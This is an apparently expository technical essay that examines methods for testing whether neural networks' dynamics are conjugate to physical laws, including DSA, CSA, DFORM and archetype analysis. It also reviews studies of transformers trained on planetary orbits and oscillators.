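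In the two-symbol system, one measurement is 1 or -1 depending on the symbol at position 0. One step later it depends on position 1, then on position 2, and so on. A product of such measurements at several positions also shifts by one position per step. Together with the constants, these products are enough to build every measurement with finite variance. The Koopman operator therefore leaves constants unchanged and sends each product to the next one in its chain, and there are infinitely many separate chains.

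With three symbols, each position needs two basic measurements instead of one, but the chains still form a countably infinite list, so we can pair the chains of the two systems one to one. This pairing defines a unitary operator, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of an orthogonal matrix, that turns one Koopman operator exactly into the other.

Yet the shifts are not conjugate. A sequence that repeats after n steps is determined by n symbols, so there are 2ⁿ such sequences in one system and 3ⁿ in the other. The topological entropies, log 2 and log 3, also differ. The pairing of chains does not detect these differences because it does not preserve products of measurements.

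The shifts are chaotic, and their only eigenvalue is 1, which belongs to the constant functions. Systems that settle to a fixed point, by contrast, have separate eigenvalues that give the rates at which they settle. Redman and colleagues acknowledge that equal eigenvalues do not imply conjugacy for systems like the shifts. A small DSA distance is therefore especially weak evidence of conjugacy for a network trained on chaotic data.

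### Why a large distance doesn't rule it out

Orthogonal alignment isn't necessary for conjugacy either. The operator C preserves the size of measurements only if h preserves the weight we give each set of states. If we weight sets by their length, the invertible map h(x) = x + θ sin(πx) on [0, 1] stretches some parts of the interval and compresses others, so its C is not orthogonal. DSA can then report a large distance between two conjugate systems.

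We could instead weight states by how often each recording visits them. If h carries one recording's distribution to the other's, C then becomes orthogonal, however unevenly h stretches the space. The conjugacy between the tent and logistic maps is one such h. Whitening moves DSA towards this weighting. But the r coordinates of one system must also be able to express the translated coordinates of the other, and a limited set of delayed readings usually can't do this when h is nonlinear.

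### Allowing only alignments that come from a coordinate map

The replacement that Godara and colleagues propose, Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis (CSA), goes back to searching for h. Choose a list of measurements Φ for the first system and Ψ for the second, and fit matrices F and G such that

Φ(f(x)) ≈ F Φ(x), Ψ(g(y)) ≈ G Ψ(y).

Next, choose a family of invertible candidate maps h_θ, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters. For each θ, linear regression finds the matrix P_θ that best expresses the translated measurements Ψ(h_θ(x)) in terms of Φ(x). If h_θ is a conjugacy and the lists contain enough measurements, P_θF and GP_θ are equal. The CSA distance is the smallest relative mismatch over the family:

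d = min over θ of ‖P_θF - GP_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖.

Godara and colleagues prove that P_θ approaches the true operator C as the data and the lists of measurements grow. Unlike C in DSA, P_θ doesn't have to be orthogonal, invertible or even square.

One experiment compared DSA and CSA on ten logistic maps kx(1 - x), with k from 2 to 4. It first measured the distances between all pairs with both maps in the same coordinates. It then changed the coordinates of one map in each pair with h(x) = x + θ sin(πx) and checked whether the pattern of distances stayed the same. As θ rose to 0.3, the correlation between the old and new distances fell below 0.5 for DSA but stayed close to 1 for CSA. CSA's search also recovered approximately the right θ.

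In a second test, they left the maps unchanged but described one map in each pair with sines and cosines and the other with polynomials. The correlation was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA, and the errors were 0.212 and 0.741. The errors add no independent information, because each is what remains after the best straight-line fit and equals √(1 - r²), where r is the correlation. The fit allows any shift and rescaling, so a high correlation doesn't mean that identical maps received a distance of zero.

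Neither test shows that CSA can detect topological conjugacy in general. The logistic maps with k strictly between 2 and 3 are all topologically conjugate, but their multipliers at the stable fixed point differ, so the conjugacies between them are not smooth and cannot belong to the family h_θ, which contains only smooth maps. As with DSA, CSA's result in this experiment concerns smooth conjugacy.

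A third test used delay embeddings, as DSA normally does. Godara and colleagues compared each of two contractions towards the midpoint of an interval, with rates 0.5 and 0.8, with copies of it produced by wavy changes of coordinates. The CSA distance never exceeded about 0.08 for any of these changes. They divided the DSA distance by the square root of the number of coordinates to make the scales comparable, and it rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8.

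They attribute the failure to the orthogonality of C, but here even a search over all invertible matrices would fail. Readings of the plain contraction with rate r yield only the eigenvalues 1 and r. Position in the disguised copy is a nonlinear function of position in the plain one, so readings of the copy also contain terms that decay at the rates r³, r⁵ and so on. (The disguise is symmetric about the midpoint, which removes the even powers.) The fitted matrices therefore have different eigenvalues, and a change of basis can't alter eigenvalues. Takens's theorem implies that both sets of readings determine the state, but not that they lead to similar matrices.

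In all three tests, CSA's family of candidates contained the true h, a considerable advantage that Godara and colleagues acknowledge. In the third test, CSA also used the known equations to compute measurements at states outside the recordings. For a trained network, nobody knows h beforehand, although an investigator can usually run the network from any chosen state. Godara and colleagues suggest using invertible neural networks as the family of candidates, as the DFORM method does.

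A larger family would need safeguards against maps that are invertible but nearly constant. For example, x¹⁰⁰ is invertible on the interval from 0 to 1, but it sends nearly the whole interval very close to 0, a fixed point of every logistic map. With this h, the translated measurements barely change from one step to the next, so P_θF and GP_θ are both close to P_θ, as long as G predicts well near 0. The distance is therefore small for any two logistic maps. ConjTest failed in the same way with a constant h. A limit on how steep h may be would exclude maps like x¹⁰⁰.

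### Comparing training runs

The same tools can compare how networks learn, with the network's weights as the state and one step of training as the rule. Ostrow and colleagues applied DSA to 21 summary statistics of image-recognition networks during training. A simple classifier using the resulting distances was 88.5% accurate at identifying which of four learning rules a group of networks had used, compared with about 55% for an earlier classifier. Its accuracy averaged 81% over a wide range of DSA settings.

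Redman and colleagues compared the Koopman eigenvalues of training runs directly. One advantage is that the eigenvalues stay the same when a network's hidden units are reordered, because reordering is a conjugacy. It changes the network's list of weights but not its behaviour. They measured the difference between two sets of eigenvalues by how far one set has to move to match the other. As a check, they shuffled eigenvalues between the sets and counted how often the shuffled sets were at least as far apart as the real ones. A low percentage is evidence that the real sets differ.

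| Training runs compared | Shuffles at least as far apart |
|---|---|
| Online mirror descent and online gradient descent | 25% |
| Either of these and the bisection method | 0% |
| Networks with 10 and 40 hidden units | 81% |
| Networks with 5 and 40 hidden units | 55% |
| LeNet and ResNet-20, first four blocks of 100 steps | 2%, 2%, 0%, 4% |

The first two rows test the method on cases with known answers. Mirror descent and gradient descent are optimisation methods related by a nonlinear change of variables, and bisection is conjugate to neither. The method gave the expected result, although 25% only means that the test found no clear difference.

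The comparison of network widths is less convincing. Redman and colleagues conclude that networks with 5 and 40 hidden units have non-conjugate training dynamics, because their eigenvalues do not overlap and a different statistical test found significant differences, although the shuffle test did not. Exact conjugacy is impossible anyway because the networks have different numbers of weights, as do LeNet and ResNet-20, two image-recognition networks. In such cases it would be more informative to test whether the smaller network's eigenvalues appear among the larger one's, as a semiconjugacy requires.

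Redman and colleagues also studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but gives correct answers to new ones only much later. They trained transformers on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Those trained normally showed grokking, while those whose overall weight size was held constant generalised without the delay. During the first 100 steps, the two groups had almost the same test loss but different eigenvalues. The constrained group had a pair on the unit circle, which means steady oscillation, and the unconstrained group had a pair outside it, which means growth.

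Redman and colleagues suggest that such differences might make it possible to predict grokking. But the theorem they cite covers systems that converge to a stable fixed point, where no continuous measurement can have an eigenvalue outside the unit circle. So unless the fitted eigenvalues are wrong, the theorem doesn't apply to the unconstrained runs over these 100 steps. The constraint also changes the training rule from the first step, so the different eigenvalues may be a direct effect of the constraint, unrelated to grokking. Comparing runs that grok with runs that don't, all trained under the same rule, would separate the two explanations.

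## Learning a nonlinear coordinate map between two networks

When the rough form of the coordinate map is unknown, an invertible neural network can be trained to find one from a very large family of candidates. *DFORM* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach, comparing velocities directly instead of fitting linear operators. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025) revises the method and extends it to systems of different dimension.

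### Matching directions of motion

Take two systems of the same dimension n, x' = f(x) and y' = g(y), and a candidate map h. Translating every velocity of f with the Jacobian of h gives a set of velocities on the y-space, the pushforward of f:

(h₊f)(y) = Dh(x) f(x), where x = h⁻¹(y).

If the pushforward equals g everywhere, h is a smooth conjugacy. By default, DFORM requires only that the two velocities point the same way. Its orbital similarity loss at a state y is the squared distance between the two velocities after each has been scaled to length 1, divided by n. This equals

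(2/n)(1 - cos α),

where α is the angle between them. If the loss is zero everywhere, then Dh(x) f(x) = c(x) g(h(x)) for some positive factor c, which may vary from place to place. Chen and colleagues call this smooth orbital equivalence. It is stricter than orbital equivalence with a merely continuous map, because the eigenvalues at corresponding fixed points must agree up to a common factor.

The average loss depends on which states we average over. In the first version, Chen and colleagues found that when f had one rest point and g had three, training sometimes squeezed all the orbits of f into a small part of the y-space where the two systems agreed. The average over typical states of f was then excellent, although most of g had no counterpart. The full version therefore minimises the sum of two losses. One pushes f forward and averages over chosen states of g, and the other pulls g back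 and averages over chosen states of f. The final score, orbital similarity, is the smaller of the two average cosines. A perfect match scores 1, and a score of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18° between the velocities.

The map h applies an invertible linear map with a shift, then deforms the space using a neural differential equation. A small network assigns a velocity to every location, and each point follows these velocities for one unit of time. Running the motion backwards inverts the deformation. The deformation can't reflect the space, so any reflection has to come from the linear part. Training fits the linear part alone, then both parts together, usually with the learning rate cut to a tenth. Optional penalties keep the linear part close to a rotation and the deformation small.

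### Pairs with a known answer

The first version used a different invertible network with no separate linear part. Chen and colleagues tested it on systems whose relation they knew. The two-dimensional ones were Van der Pol oscillators, which settle into a repeating cycle, and systems with two stable rest points. The table gives average scores, and "disguised" means that the second system is the first written in other coordinates.

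| Pair | Exact smooth match possible? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, disguised by a linear map | yes | 0.915 |
| System with two stable rest points, disguised by a linear map | yes | 0.919 |
| 64-unit recurrent network, disguised by a rotation or reflection | yes | 0.925 |
| 32-dimensional linear system, disguised by a linear map | yes | 0.950 |
| Linear systems with the same signs and types of eigenvalue | not in general | 0.946 |
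| Linear systems with three quarters of the eigenvalue signs in common | no | 0.840 |
| Linear systems with half of the signs in common | no | 0.515 |

The search for a coordinate map sometimes failed even in two dimensions, where it should have been easy. Chen and colleagues trained three times on each pair and kept the best score, which exceeded 0.99 for 22 of 30 Van der Pol pairs and 26 of 30 pairs with two rest points. Given the overall averages, the other eight Van der Pol pairs must have averaged about 0.7, and the other four pairs with two rest points about 0.4. All these pairs are exactly equivalent, so the low scores come entirely from failed searches. Some equivalent pairs therefore scored well below linear systems that aren't even orbitally equivalent.

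The score also did not distinguish smooth equivalence from the looser kind. Linear systems related by a linear map averaged 0.950, and those that shared only the signs and types of their eigenvalues averaged 0.946. The full version did better on this comparison when Chen and colleagues used only the linear part of h. Alignment stayed above 0.95 for linearly related systems, even in 128 dimensions. For the others it was lower, but mostly above 0.8. Restricting the map probably helped, but they had also changed the training method.

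They then tried the full nonlinear map on two Van der Pol oscillators, one with a nearly circular cycle and one with a strongly distorted cycle. Alignment rose from 0.904 with a linear map to 0.971. An exact smooth match is impossible because the rest point inside the cycle has complex eigenvalues in one system, where trajectories spiral outward, and a repeated real eigenvalue in the other, where they leave without spiraling. This mismatch has little effect on the score because it matters only in a small part of the sampled region.

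Even when a perfect match exists, the data don't determine h uniquely. Moving every state of f forward by a fixed time before applying h leaves the pushforward unchanged. For linear systems, so does first applying any invertible matrix that commutes with the system's matrix. Chen and colleagues prove both facts and show that this ambiguity can cause errors in nonlinear systems. They disguised recurrent networks of up to 128 units with linear maps. In some training runs, h matched the motion near the origin almost perfectly but put the other rest points in the wrong places. Of five runs, they kept the one that matched these rest points best. The match was then close to perfect for disguises that preserve length and generally above 0.9 for the rest. Because they selected runs by the same measure they report, a single run would often do worse.

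Systems that are not equivalent can also score well. Chen and colleagues compared a system that has a whole line of rest points with slightly altered versions that had either one stable rest point or two. The versions with one stable rest point scored almost perfectly against each other, as did those with two. Scores between the two groups were much lower, but the original system was quite similar to both. In the first version, they compared 20 recurrent networks trained to remember a location on a circle and report it after a rotation. Half received the required rotation as an input, and half through a change in their connections. SVCCA, which looks for correlated directions in two sets of trajectories, separated the two designs. DFORM rated most of the networks as similar, although they differed in the number of stable rest points.

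Chen and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since such networks behave alike when there is some noise. But networks with different numbers of rest points cannot be orbitally equivalent, so a high score is evidence of similar motion over the sampled states, not of equivalence.

### Finding a small system inside a large one

A physical law usually has far fewer dimensions than the network. The full version of DFORM can compare an n-dimensional network with an m-dimensional template, using two further losses. One compares only the first m coordinates of the translated velocity with the template. If they match in both direction and speed at every network state, the map from network states to those m coordinates is a semiconjugacy. The other loss applies only on the surface where the remaining coordinates are zero. It requires velocities there to stay within the surface and follow the template,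 so it tests for an invariant subset. Like any test on an invariant subset, it doesn't test states just off the surface, so both losses are useful.

Chen and colleagues first tested whether DFORM could recover known systems that they had hidden. They joined a two-dimensional system with two stable rest points and two saddles to a 16-unit recurrent network, then mixed all 18 coordinates with a length-preserving linear map. A saddle attracts trajectories from some directions and repels them in others, so simulations from random states almost never find one. The fitted map reached a similarity above 0.9, and its inverse placed both kinds of rest point very close to their true positions. In a second test, DFORM almost perfectly recovered a hidden saddle cycle, a periodic orbit that also attracts in some directions and repels in others. In both tests the template was the hidden system itself and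 the map used to hide it was linear, so the results show that the search can work when the hypothesis is exactly right.

A harder test used 30 models of brain activity, each with 100 units and fitted to scans of one person at rest. Earlier simulations had found stable cycles in 11 of them. Chen and colleagues used a linear map to match every model to a simple two-dimensional cycle. Models with a stable cycle scored high, with a boundary at about 0.8. Some models without one also scored high, which Chen and colleagues attribute to structures of similar shape.

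The result depended on where they sampled the states. They had originally drawn the states from the regions each model occupies under slight noise. When they instead drew 5%, 15% and then 50% of the states from a broad distribution around the origin, the match to the cycles worsened and the gap between the two groups of models narrowed.

### Sparse measurements and timed trajectories

DFORM needs the velocity at every state it samples, which is easy to compute for a network with known weights but not for most laboratory systems. Friedman, Moriel and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Nonlinear Dynamics via Smooth Prototype Equivalences*, adapted the method to a fixed set of measured positions and velocities. They wanted to study gene activity in single cells, where measuring a cell destroys it, so nobody can follow it over time.

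Their method (SPE) fits an invertible map from the data to a template such as

r' = r(a - r²), θ' = ω,

where r is the distance from the centre and θ the angle around it. If a is positive, trajectories settle onto a circle of radius √a, and if a is negative they fall into the centre. The loss compares directions only, as in DFORM, but averages only over the measured points. SPE therefore ignores speed and also any part of the template that has no data near it. To classify a system, Friedman and colleagues fit one map for each template and choose the template with the smallest loss.

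In tests on seven families of two-dimensional systems, SPE distinguished cycles from stable rest points with 68% to 97% accuracy when given noisy velocities on a dense grid, and with about 70% accuracy on average when given only 50 measurements. Guessing would give 50%. In a model of three genes that suppress one another in turn, SPE located the cycle in the full six-dimensional space. It also recovered the cell-division cycle from measurements of human cells. The fit did not use a list of marker genes, but the expected ones rose and fell in opposite phases.

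More flexible maps made classification worse. With 250 measurements per system, accuracy was 88.7% for the smallest map and 77.3% for the largest, because a flexible map can distort the wrong template to fit the data. Friedman and colleagues penalise maps that greatly expand or contract the space, and suggest a check for overfitting. They paired clockwise data with an anticlockwise template, which their maps can't match because the maps can't reflect. They then refitted each pair five times, each time leaving out a random half of the data. The position of the fitted cycle varied much more for mismatched pairs than for correct ones. This check can detect a fit that depends on a few points, but it would miss a wrong law that fits the data smoothly.

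In *Dynamical Archetype Analysis* (2025), Ságodi and Park include timing in the comparison. They translate the first recorded state into the template's coordinates, run the template forward, translate the result back and compare it with the recording at every time step. The template may have adjustable parameters, such as the speed around a cycle. They report the remaining distance and also the complexity of the map, measured by how far its Jacobian is from the identity matrix, so readers can see whether a good match required a complex map.

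The comparison covers a finite time because brains and trained networks also have a finite time to complete a task. It therefore leaves out anything that happens after the recording ends, including slow drift that would eventually bring the system to rest. Ságodi and Park chose a finite window so that a system that drifts very slowly along a ring would match one that can rest anywhere on it.

They compared each of several systems with five templates: a single stable rest point, two stable rest points, a line of rest points, a ring of rest points and a cycle. Oscillators matched the cycle best, while distorted rings and a recurrent network trained to keep track of a direction matched the ring. Dynamical Similarity Analysis did not clearly make these matches, and SPE put the distorted ring in the wrong place. Methods that use only the direction of motion are at a disadvantage here because motion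 along such a ring is extremely slow or absent, so its direction carries little information.

### Using these methods to test a physical law

None of these experiments included a pendulum or any other frictionless oscillator. In their full-version tests of eigenvalue signs, Chen and colleagues left out purely imaginary eigenvalues because they are statistically rare, but a frictionless pendulum has such eigenvalues at its lowest point. We therefore have to work out from the methods' definitions how they would behave on a pendulum.

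By default, DFORM cannot distinguish a swinging pendulum from a harmonic oscillator. A coordinate map can match each state of the pendulum with the oscillator state that has the same action and angle. Both states then move around closed orbits in the same direction, and the translated velocities differ only by the ratio of the two frequencies, so the score is exactly 1. The same holds for the cubic oscillator within its region of oscillation. The comparison therefore discards the curve ω(J), which is what identifies the pendulum.

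Friction changes the shape of the orbits, but orbital similarity barely registers it because the cosine of a small angle is close to 1. If one oscillator moves in circles without friction and another spirals inwards, losing 27% of its amplitude per turn, their velocities differ in direction by only 2.9° at every point. The score is therefore 0.999 even without a change of coordinates. This makes orbital similarity a poor test of whether a network conserves energy, and running the network for many swings is a better one.

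DFORM has an option that preserves timing by comparing velocities without first scaling them to length 1. The loss then reaches zero only for a smooth conjugacy. Chen and colleagues expect this option to be useful for systems in which speed matters, such as those with slow drift, but they report no experiments with it. The investigator has to refit h with this option before comparing periods, because the default loss doesn't determine how h pairs the network's swings with the pendulum's. A comparison made after a default fit could reject a correct network.

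With timing restored, the harmonic oscillator fails, but the cubic oscillator still passes on ordinary swings. One can exclude it by including states around the unstable equilibrium, where the rates differ. (The default comparison would not detect this difference, because it allows a common factor.) If the system has designated positions and momenta, one can instead use a network for h that is symplectic by construction.

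Dynamical Archetype Analysis needs a long enough recording to detect differences in period. Suppose the template is a harmonic oscillator with adjustable speed and the data are pendulum swings of up to 90°. At the single speed that best fits all the swings, the template is out of phase by at most about 30° after one full swing, but by up to about 150° after five. In a chaotic system, however, even a nearly perfect copy would fail a long comparison because small errors grow quickly. In the Lorenz system, an error of one part in a thousand grows to the size of the attractor in about eight time units. Comparing velocities state by state avoids this problem.

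The choice of states matters as much as the choice of loss. Chen and colleagues recommend sampling the states that a model visits in normal operation. This suits a test of whether two networks do their task in a similar way, but a law also applies to states outside the training data. If a network trained on small swings had a false rest point at 120°, a sample of its normal states would not reveal it. Even if the sample included a few states near that point, they would hardly change the average mismatch, so the investigator should also look at the worst mismatches and where they occur.

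A low score is also ambiguous, because the search may have missed a map that exists. Chen and colleagues deal with failed searches by training from several random starts, although the first version still failed on a substantial minority of easy pairs. Ságodi and Park acknowledge that if no template fits, either the library lacks the right one or the family of maps is too limited. When the law is known, one can estimate how often the search fails by building artificial networks that contain the law exactly, disguising them with maps about as complicated as the one expected, and running the same search on them. If these networks often score 0.7, a score of 0.7 is not evidence against the trained network. Running the search on artificial networks that contain the cubic oscillator or a damped pendulum would likewise show which high scores are meaningful.

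## Transformers trained on planetary orbits

A transformer computes each prediction from earlier inputs, called its context. Unlike a recurrent network, it doesn't pass a hidden state from one step to the next, so it isn't obvious what a coordinate map should take as input. Two studies of planetary orbits examined whether transformers learn Newton's law of gravity. Neither tested for conjugacy, and their results look different once we allow for a change of coordinates.

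### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and up to ten planets with semi-major axes of 0.3 to 42 AU (1 AU is the Earth's distance from the sun). The simulator ignored the planets' pull on one another and computed each path by solving Kepler's equation. The network received all positions at intervals of a week or six months, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU wide, and had to predict the next position. On new systems its R² was above 0.9999. At 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

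They then tested whether the network relies on the state used in Newtonian mechanics, which for one planet and its star consists of relative position, relative velocity and the two masses. Their inductive bias probe examines how the network generalises from a few examples. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with a random weighted sum of the six state variables as the quantity to predict. They fine-tuned (trained further) a separate copy of the network on each dataset and recorded its predictions for new orbits. For comparison, an "oracle" learned the same sums directly from the true state. If the network relied on that state, it would make similar predictions for two orbits whenever the oracle did. Instead, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

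In another test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the force vectors at 1% of the recorded points for the eight planets of our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on force magnitudes in 9,000 two-body systems and ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula, on its predictions for other systems. On five samples, the search returned five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. None was proportional to m₁m₂/r², and three didn't contain the distance. When an oracle predicted the forces from the two most similar labelled states, the same search found the correct law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample.

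### What these tests compare

One objection to these tests is that a planet's own mass barely affects its path. In these systems it could change the period by at most about 0.1%, so the network had almost no way to infer it from positions, while the oracle received it directly. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling the force vectors so that the largest on each orbit was 1 and, in the test on magnitudes, by giving the network two labelled forces from each new system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose two paths do depend on both masses. This network did about as badly, and the search returned m₁/eʳ, so missing masses can't be the whole explanation.

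The choice of coordinates is a more serious problem. Suppose a network stored orbital elements, which describe the ellipse and the planet's phase on it. The planet's x-coordinate would be a complicated function of these numbers. If the ellipse's long axis lies along x, the coordinate is a(cos u - e), where a is the semi-major axis, e is the eccentricity, and u is the eccentric anomaly, which must be found by solving Kepler's equation. A hundred examples may be too few to learn weighted sums of such functions, so the network could fail the probe even though its state was conjugate to Newton's.

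The probe that Vafa and colleagues used for orbits favours coordinates in which position and velocity are easy to read. They argue that their probe is insensitive to equivalent representations because it depends only on which inputs share a state, but that is true of the version they used on a board game, where every state received a random label. A second oracle that received the orbital elements would show how much of the network's poor score comes from the choice of coordinates.

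The five formulas probably differ because no short formula in the masses and the distance fits the network's predictions, so the search returns a different poor fit each time. One fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the five samples were random draws from the same test set, so it is unlikely that each sample followed its own law. Five different laws would be stronger evidence, because they would rule out a single coordinate map that turns the network's state into the planet's. Under such a map, the predicted force would be the same function of the physical state in every sample.

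This is still evidence against a single smooth coordinate map, as is the finding that very similar states led to different predictions. But both results come from fine-tuned networks, whose weights had changed, so they are only indirect evidence about the state of the original network.

### Coarse positions and short contexts

The failure on force vectors is surprising because, on a nearly circular orbit, the force is just the position vector reversed and rescaled, and the network receives positions as input. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found a possible reason in how the network represents positions. The network gives each of the 7,000 bins its own list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. The embeddings start out random, so those of neighbouring bins are unrelated until training relates them.

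Liu and colleagues examined the trained network with linear probes, which find the weighted sum of its internal numbers that best reproduces a given quantity. For each coordinate, the best sum had an R² of about 0.86. Over a range of 100 AU, that is a typical error of 11 AU, so the points of a circular orbit blurred into a cloud. Yet the network predicted positions very accurately, so it must have related neighbouring bins nonlinearly or in later layers. The embeddings are therefore awkward coordinates for position, which could explain why a few labelled forces weren't enough to learn from.

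To find out what improves the embeddings, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on sine waves and varied the number of bins V and the number of training positions D. The shortfall in R² followed

1 - R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Halving the number of bins reduces the shortfall by a factor of 2.5, which is slightly more than the reduction from doubling the data. Making the embeddings longer than about eight numbers gave no further improvement.

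The network can also take continuous coordinates instead of bins. Small errors then accumulated when the network ran on its own predictions, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions in the context during training largely prevented this. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave smaller errors than bins for every amount of data tested.

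Even these networks didn't represent the force accurately when they had a long context. Liu and colleagues therefore shortened the context, because Newton's equation is second order, so two successive positions determine the next. Their orbits had semi-major axes from 0.5 to 2 and eccentricities up to 0.8, in units where the gravitational constant times the star's mass is 1, with a position every 0.2 units of time. The table gives the approximate R² of the best linear probe in any layer.

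| Quantity | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force: magnitude and two components | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Ellipse: two semi-axes and the Laplace-Runge-Lenz vector | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The change between these two context lengths was gradual. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian. They call the long-context network Keplerian because it appears to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. The Keplerian network made more accurate predictions.

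Part of this pattern may come from the information in each context. The force depends only on the latest position, while the ellipse also depends on velocity. Errors of 0.01 in two positions 0.2 time units apart produce an error of about 0.07 in the velocity estimated from them, so two positions determine the ellipse much less reliably than a hundred. Every orbit in the dataset also starts at perihelion, so its first point lies in the direction of the Laplace-Runge-Lenz vector. The long-context network still receives that point at the end of the recording. Probing untrained networks with both context lengths would show how much of each R² comes from the inputs alone.

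### Ellipse and phase, or position and velocity

For one planet on a bound orbit around a star of known mass, the ellipse and phase are conjugate to position and velocity, as we saw with the orbital elements. The ellipse alone isn't a state, because it doesn't determine where the planet is or which way round it travels. But a network that combined the ellipse with the latest positions could follow exactly the same law as one that computed forces. So if no force can be read from a network, that isn't evidence that it follows a different law. The program that produced the training data of Vafa and colleagues found each path without computing a force.

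Being able to read the force from a network doesn't show that the network has learned the right law of motion. Suppose a network computes the force F per unit mass exactly and predicts the next position as 2r - r₋ + 0.04F, where r is the latest position, r₋ is the one before it, and 0.04 is the square of the time step. This is a common way to solve Newton's equation numerically, but the network would predict that a planet on a circle of radius 0.5 orbits 1.4% too fast.

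The two descriptions stop being interchangeable when something disturbs the planet. Suppose a push raises the speed of a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 by 10%. In Newton's description only the velocity changes, but the ellipse's semi-major axis rises from 1 to 1.27, its eccentricity from 0 to 0.21, and the period from 6.28 to 8.95. A network whose predictions depend only on the planet's present state should be right again as soon as it has two positions from after the push. A network that fits one ellipse to 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one for up to 20 units of time, about three of the old periods. Its predictions would depend on more than the planet's present state, even if they were perfect on every undisturbed orbit.

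A third body continually changes the ellipse of an orbit. In Newton's description, this is one more force, while the ellipse description needs extra equations for how each orbital element drifts. Neither study's training data include any pull between planets, so a network could learn the law behind the data perfectly and still mispredict a real three-body system.

Adding a new force, such as drag, would test how well the network can reuse what it has learned. A network that already computes a force can add a term for drag, but fitting ellipses will no longer work because orbits with drag aren't ellipses. The inductive bias probe measures something similar, so a low score matters to anyone who wants to use the network for new tasks, even if it doesn't settle which law the network follows.

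Systems with several planets allow another test that doesn't require a new force. The planets orbit the same star, so a recording of one planet's orbit determines how strongly the star attracts the others. A network that has learned this should be able to predict a second planet's path from its position and velocity at one moment, whereas a network that fits each path separately will need a longer stretch of the second path.

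### One law, several methods

Whether a network fits ellipses or computes forces is partly a question of method. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, looked for the method directly. They trained 25 small transformers on the positions and velocities of frictionless harmonic oscillators with various frequencies and time steps. If B is the matrix in the oscillator's equation of motion and Δt is the time step, three standard methods for finding the next state are:

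- the matrix exponential, which multiplies the present state by e^(BΔt) and is exact;
- the Taylor expansion, which approximates that exponential by a few powers of BΔt;
- the linear multistep method, which combines several earlier states and their rates of change.

Each method uses its own matrix, so they looked for these matrices in the activations. They proposed four criteria for concluding that a network uses a method. The network's activations should encode the method's matrix, and networks that encode it better should predict better. The matrix should account for most of the variation in some layer's activations. Finally, replacing activations with ones computed from the matrix should change the output predictably.

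| Result | Multistep | Taylor | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² for reading the matrix from activations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| R² for predicting activations from the matrix | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that still beat guessing after the replacement | 44% | 44% | 72% |

They conclude that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential, although they can't rule out that the transformers also use other methods. The evidence was much weaker for oscillators with friction, where none of the three matrices predicted the activations with an R² above 0.16.

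A conjugacy test can't distinguish between exact methods. For example, x₊ = 2cos(ωΔt)x - x₋ computes an oscillator's next position from the last two and produces the same motion as the matrix exponential. Approximate methods can produce a different law. With steps of one radian, a Taylor expansion up to the third power reduces the amplitude by 2.8% per step, so a network that used it would behave like an oscillator with friction when run on its own predictions. The time steps in this experiment were as long as a full period, and Kantamneni and colleagues note that the two approximate methods are inaccurate at that length.

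### A conjugacy test for an orbit transformer

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published study that runs a full conjugacy test on a transformer trained on mechanics. Such a test could have seven steps:

1. Choose the internal state.
2. Let the network run on its own predictions, and check that the chosen state determines its own next value. This excludes apparent dynamics that come from the incoming data, or from a history outside the chosen state.
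3. Start many orbits, and check that they close and that the period grows as the 3/2 power of the orbit's size. This excludes most wrong force laws, as well as a hidden oscillation with one fixed period.
4. Fit a coordinate map of limited complexity on some orbits and test it on orbits of other sizes and shapes. This excludes maps that only match the orbits used to fit them.
5. Check that the map preserves timing and has an inverse on the states in use. This excludes the right path at the wrong speed, and maps that merge different states.
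6. Repeat the procedure with an untrained network and with a wrong law, such as a force that falls as 1/r^2.1. This excludes successes that come from the inputs, the architecture or the flexibility of the map.
7. Alter the internal state and check that the output changes as the law predicts. This excludes information that we can read from the network but that the network doesn't use.

For the first step, the simplest choice is the context itself, which is a delay embedding when the network runs on its own predictions. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) reports evidence that the network's internal processing also resembles a delay embedding. Transformers trained on three-variable systems forecast unfamiliar systems with up to 25 variables, and they adapted the embedding to the number of variables.

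When the transformer's context is two positions, its state has four numbers, as many as the law needs. Orbital mechanics gives the map from these numbers to position and velocity, so we don't have to fit one. The conjugacy test then only has to check whether the predicted next position agrees with the law for every pair of positions in the region of interest. The activations between input and output are relevant to how the transformer computes its prediction, but we don't need them to test whether it has learned the law.

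A context of 100 positions has 200 numbers, and the contexts that come from real orbits fill only a four-dimensional surface in that 200-dimensional space. The test must therefore also cover contexts just off that surface. A short context wouldn't be enough with the bins of Vafa and colleagues, because a planet like Neptune moves only about one and a half bins in a week, and two successive readings therefore give a very poor estimate of its velocity.

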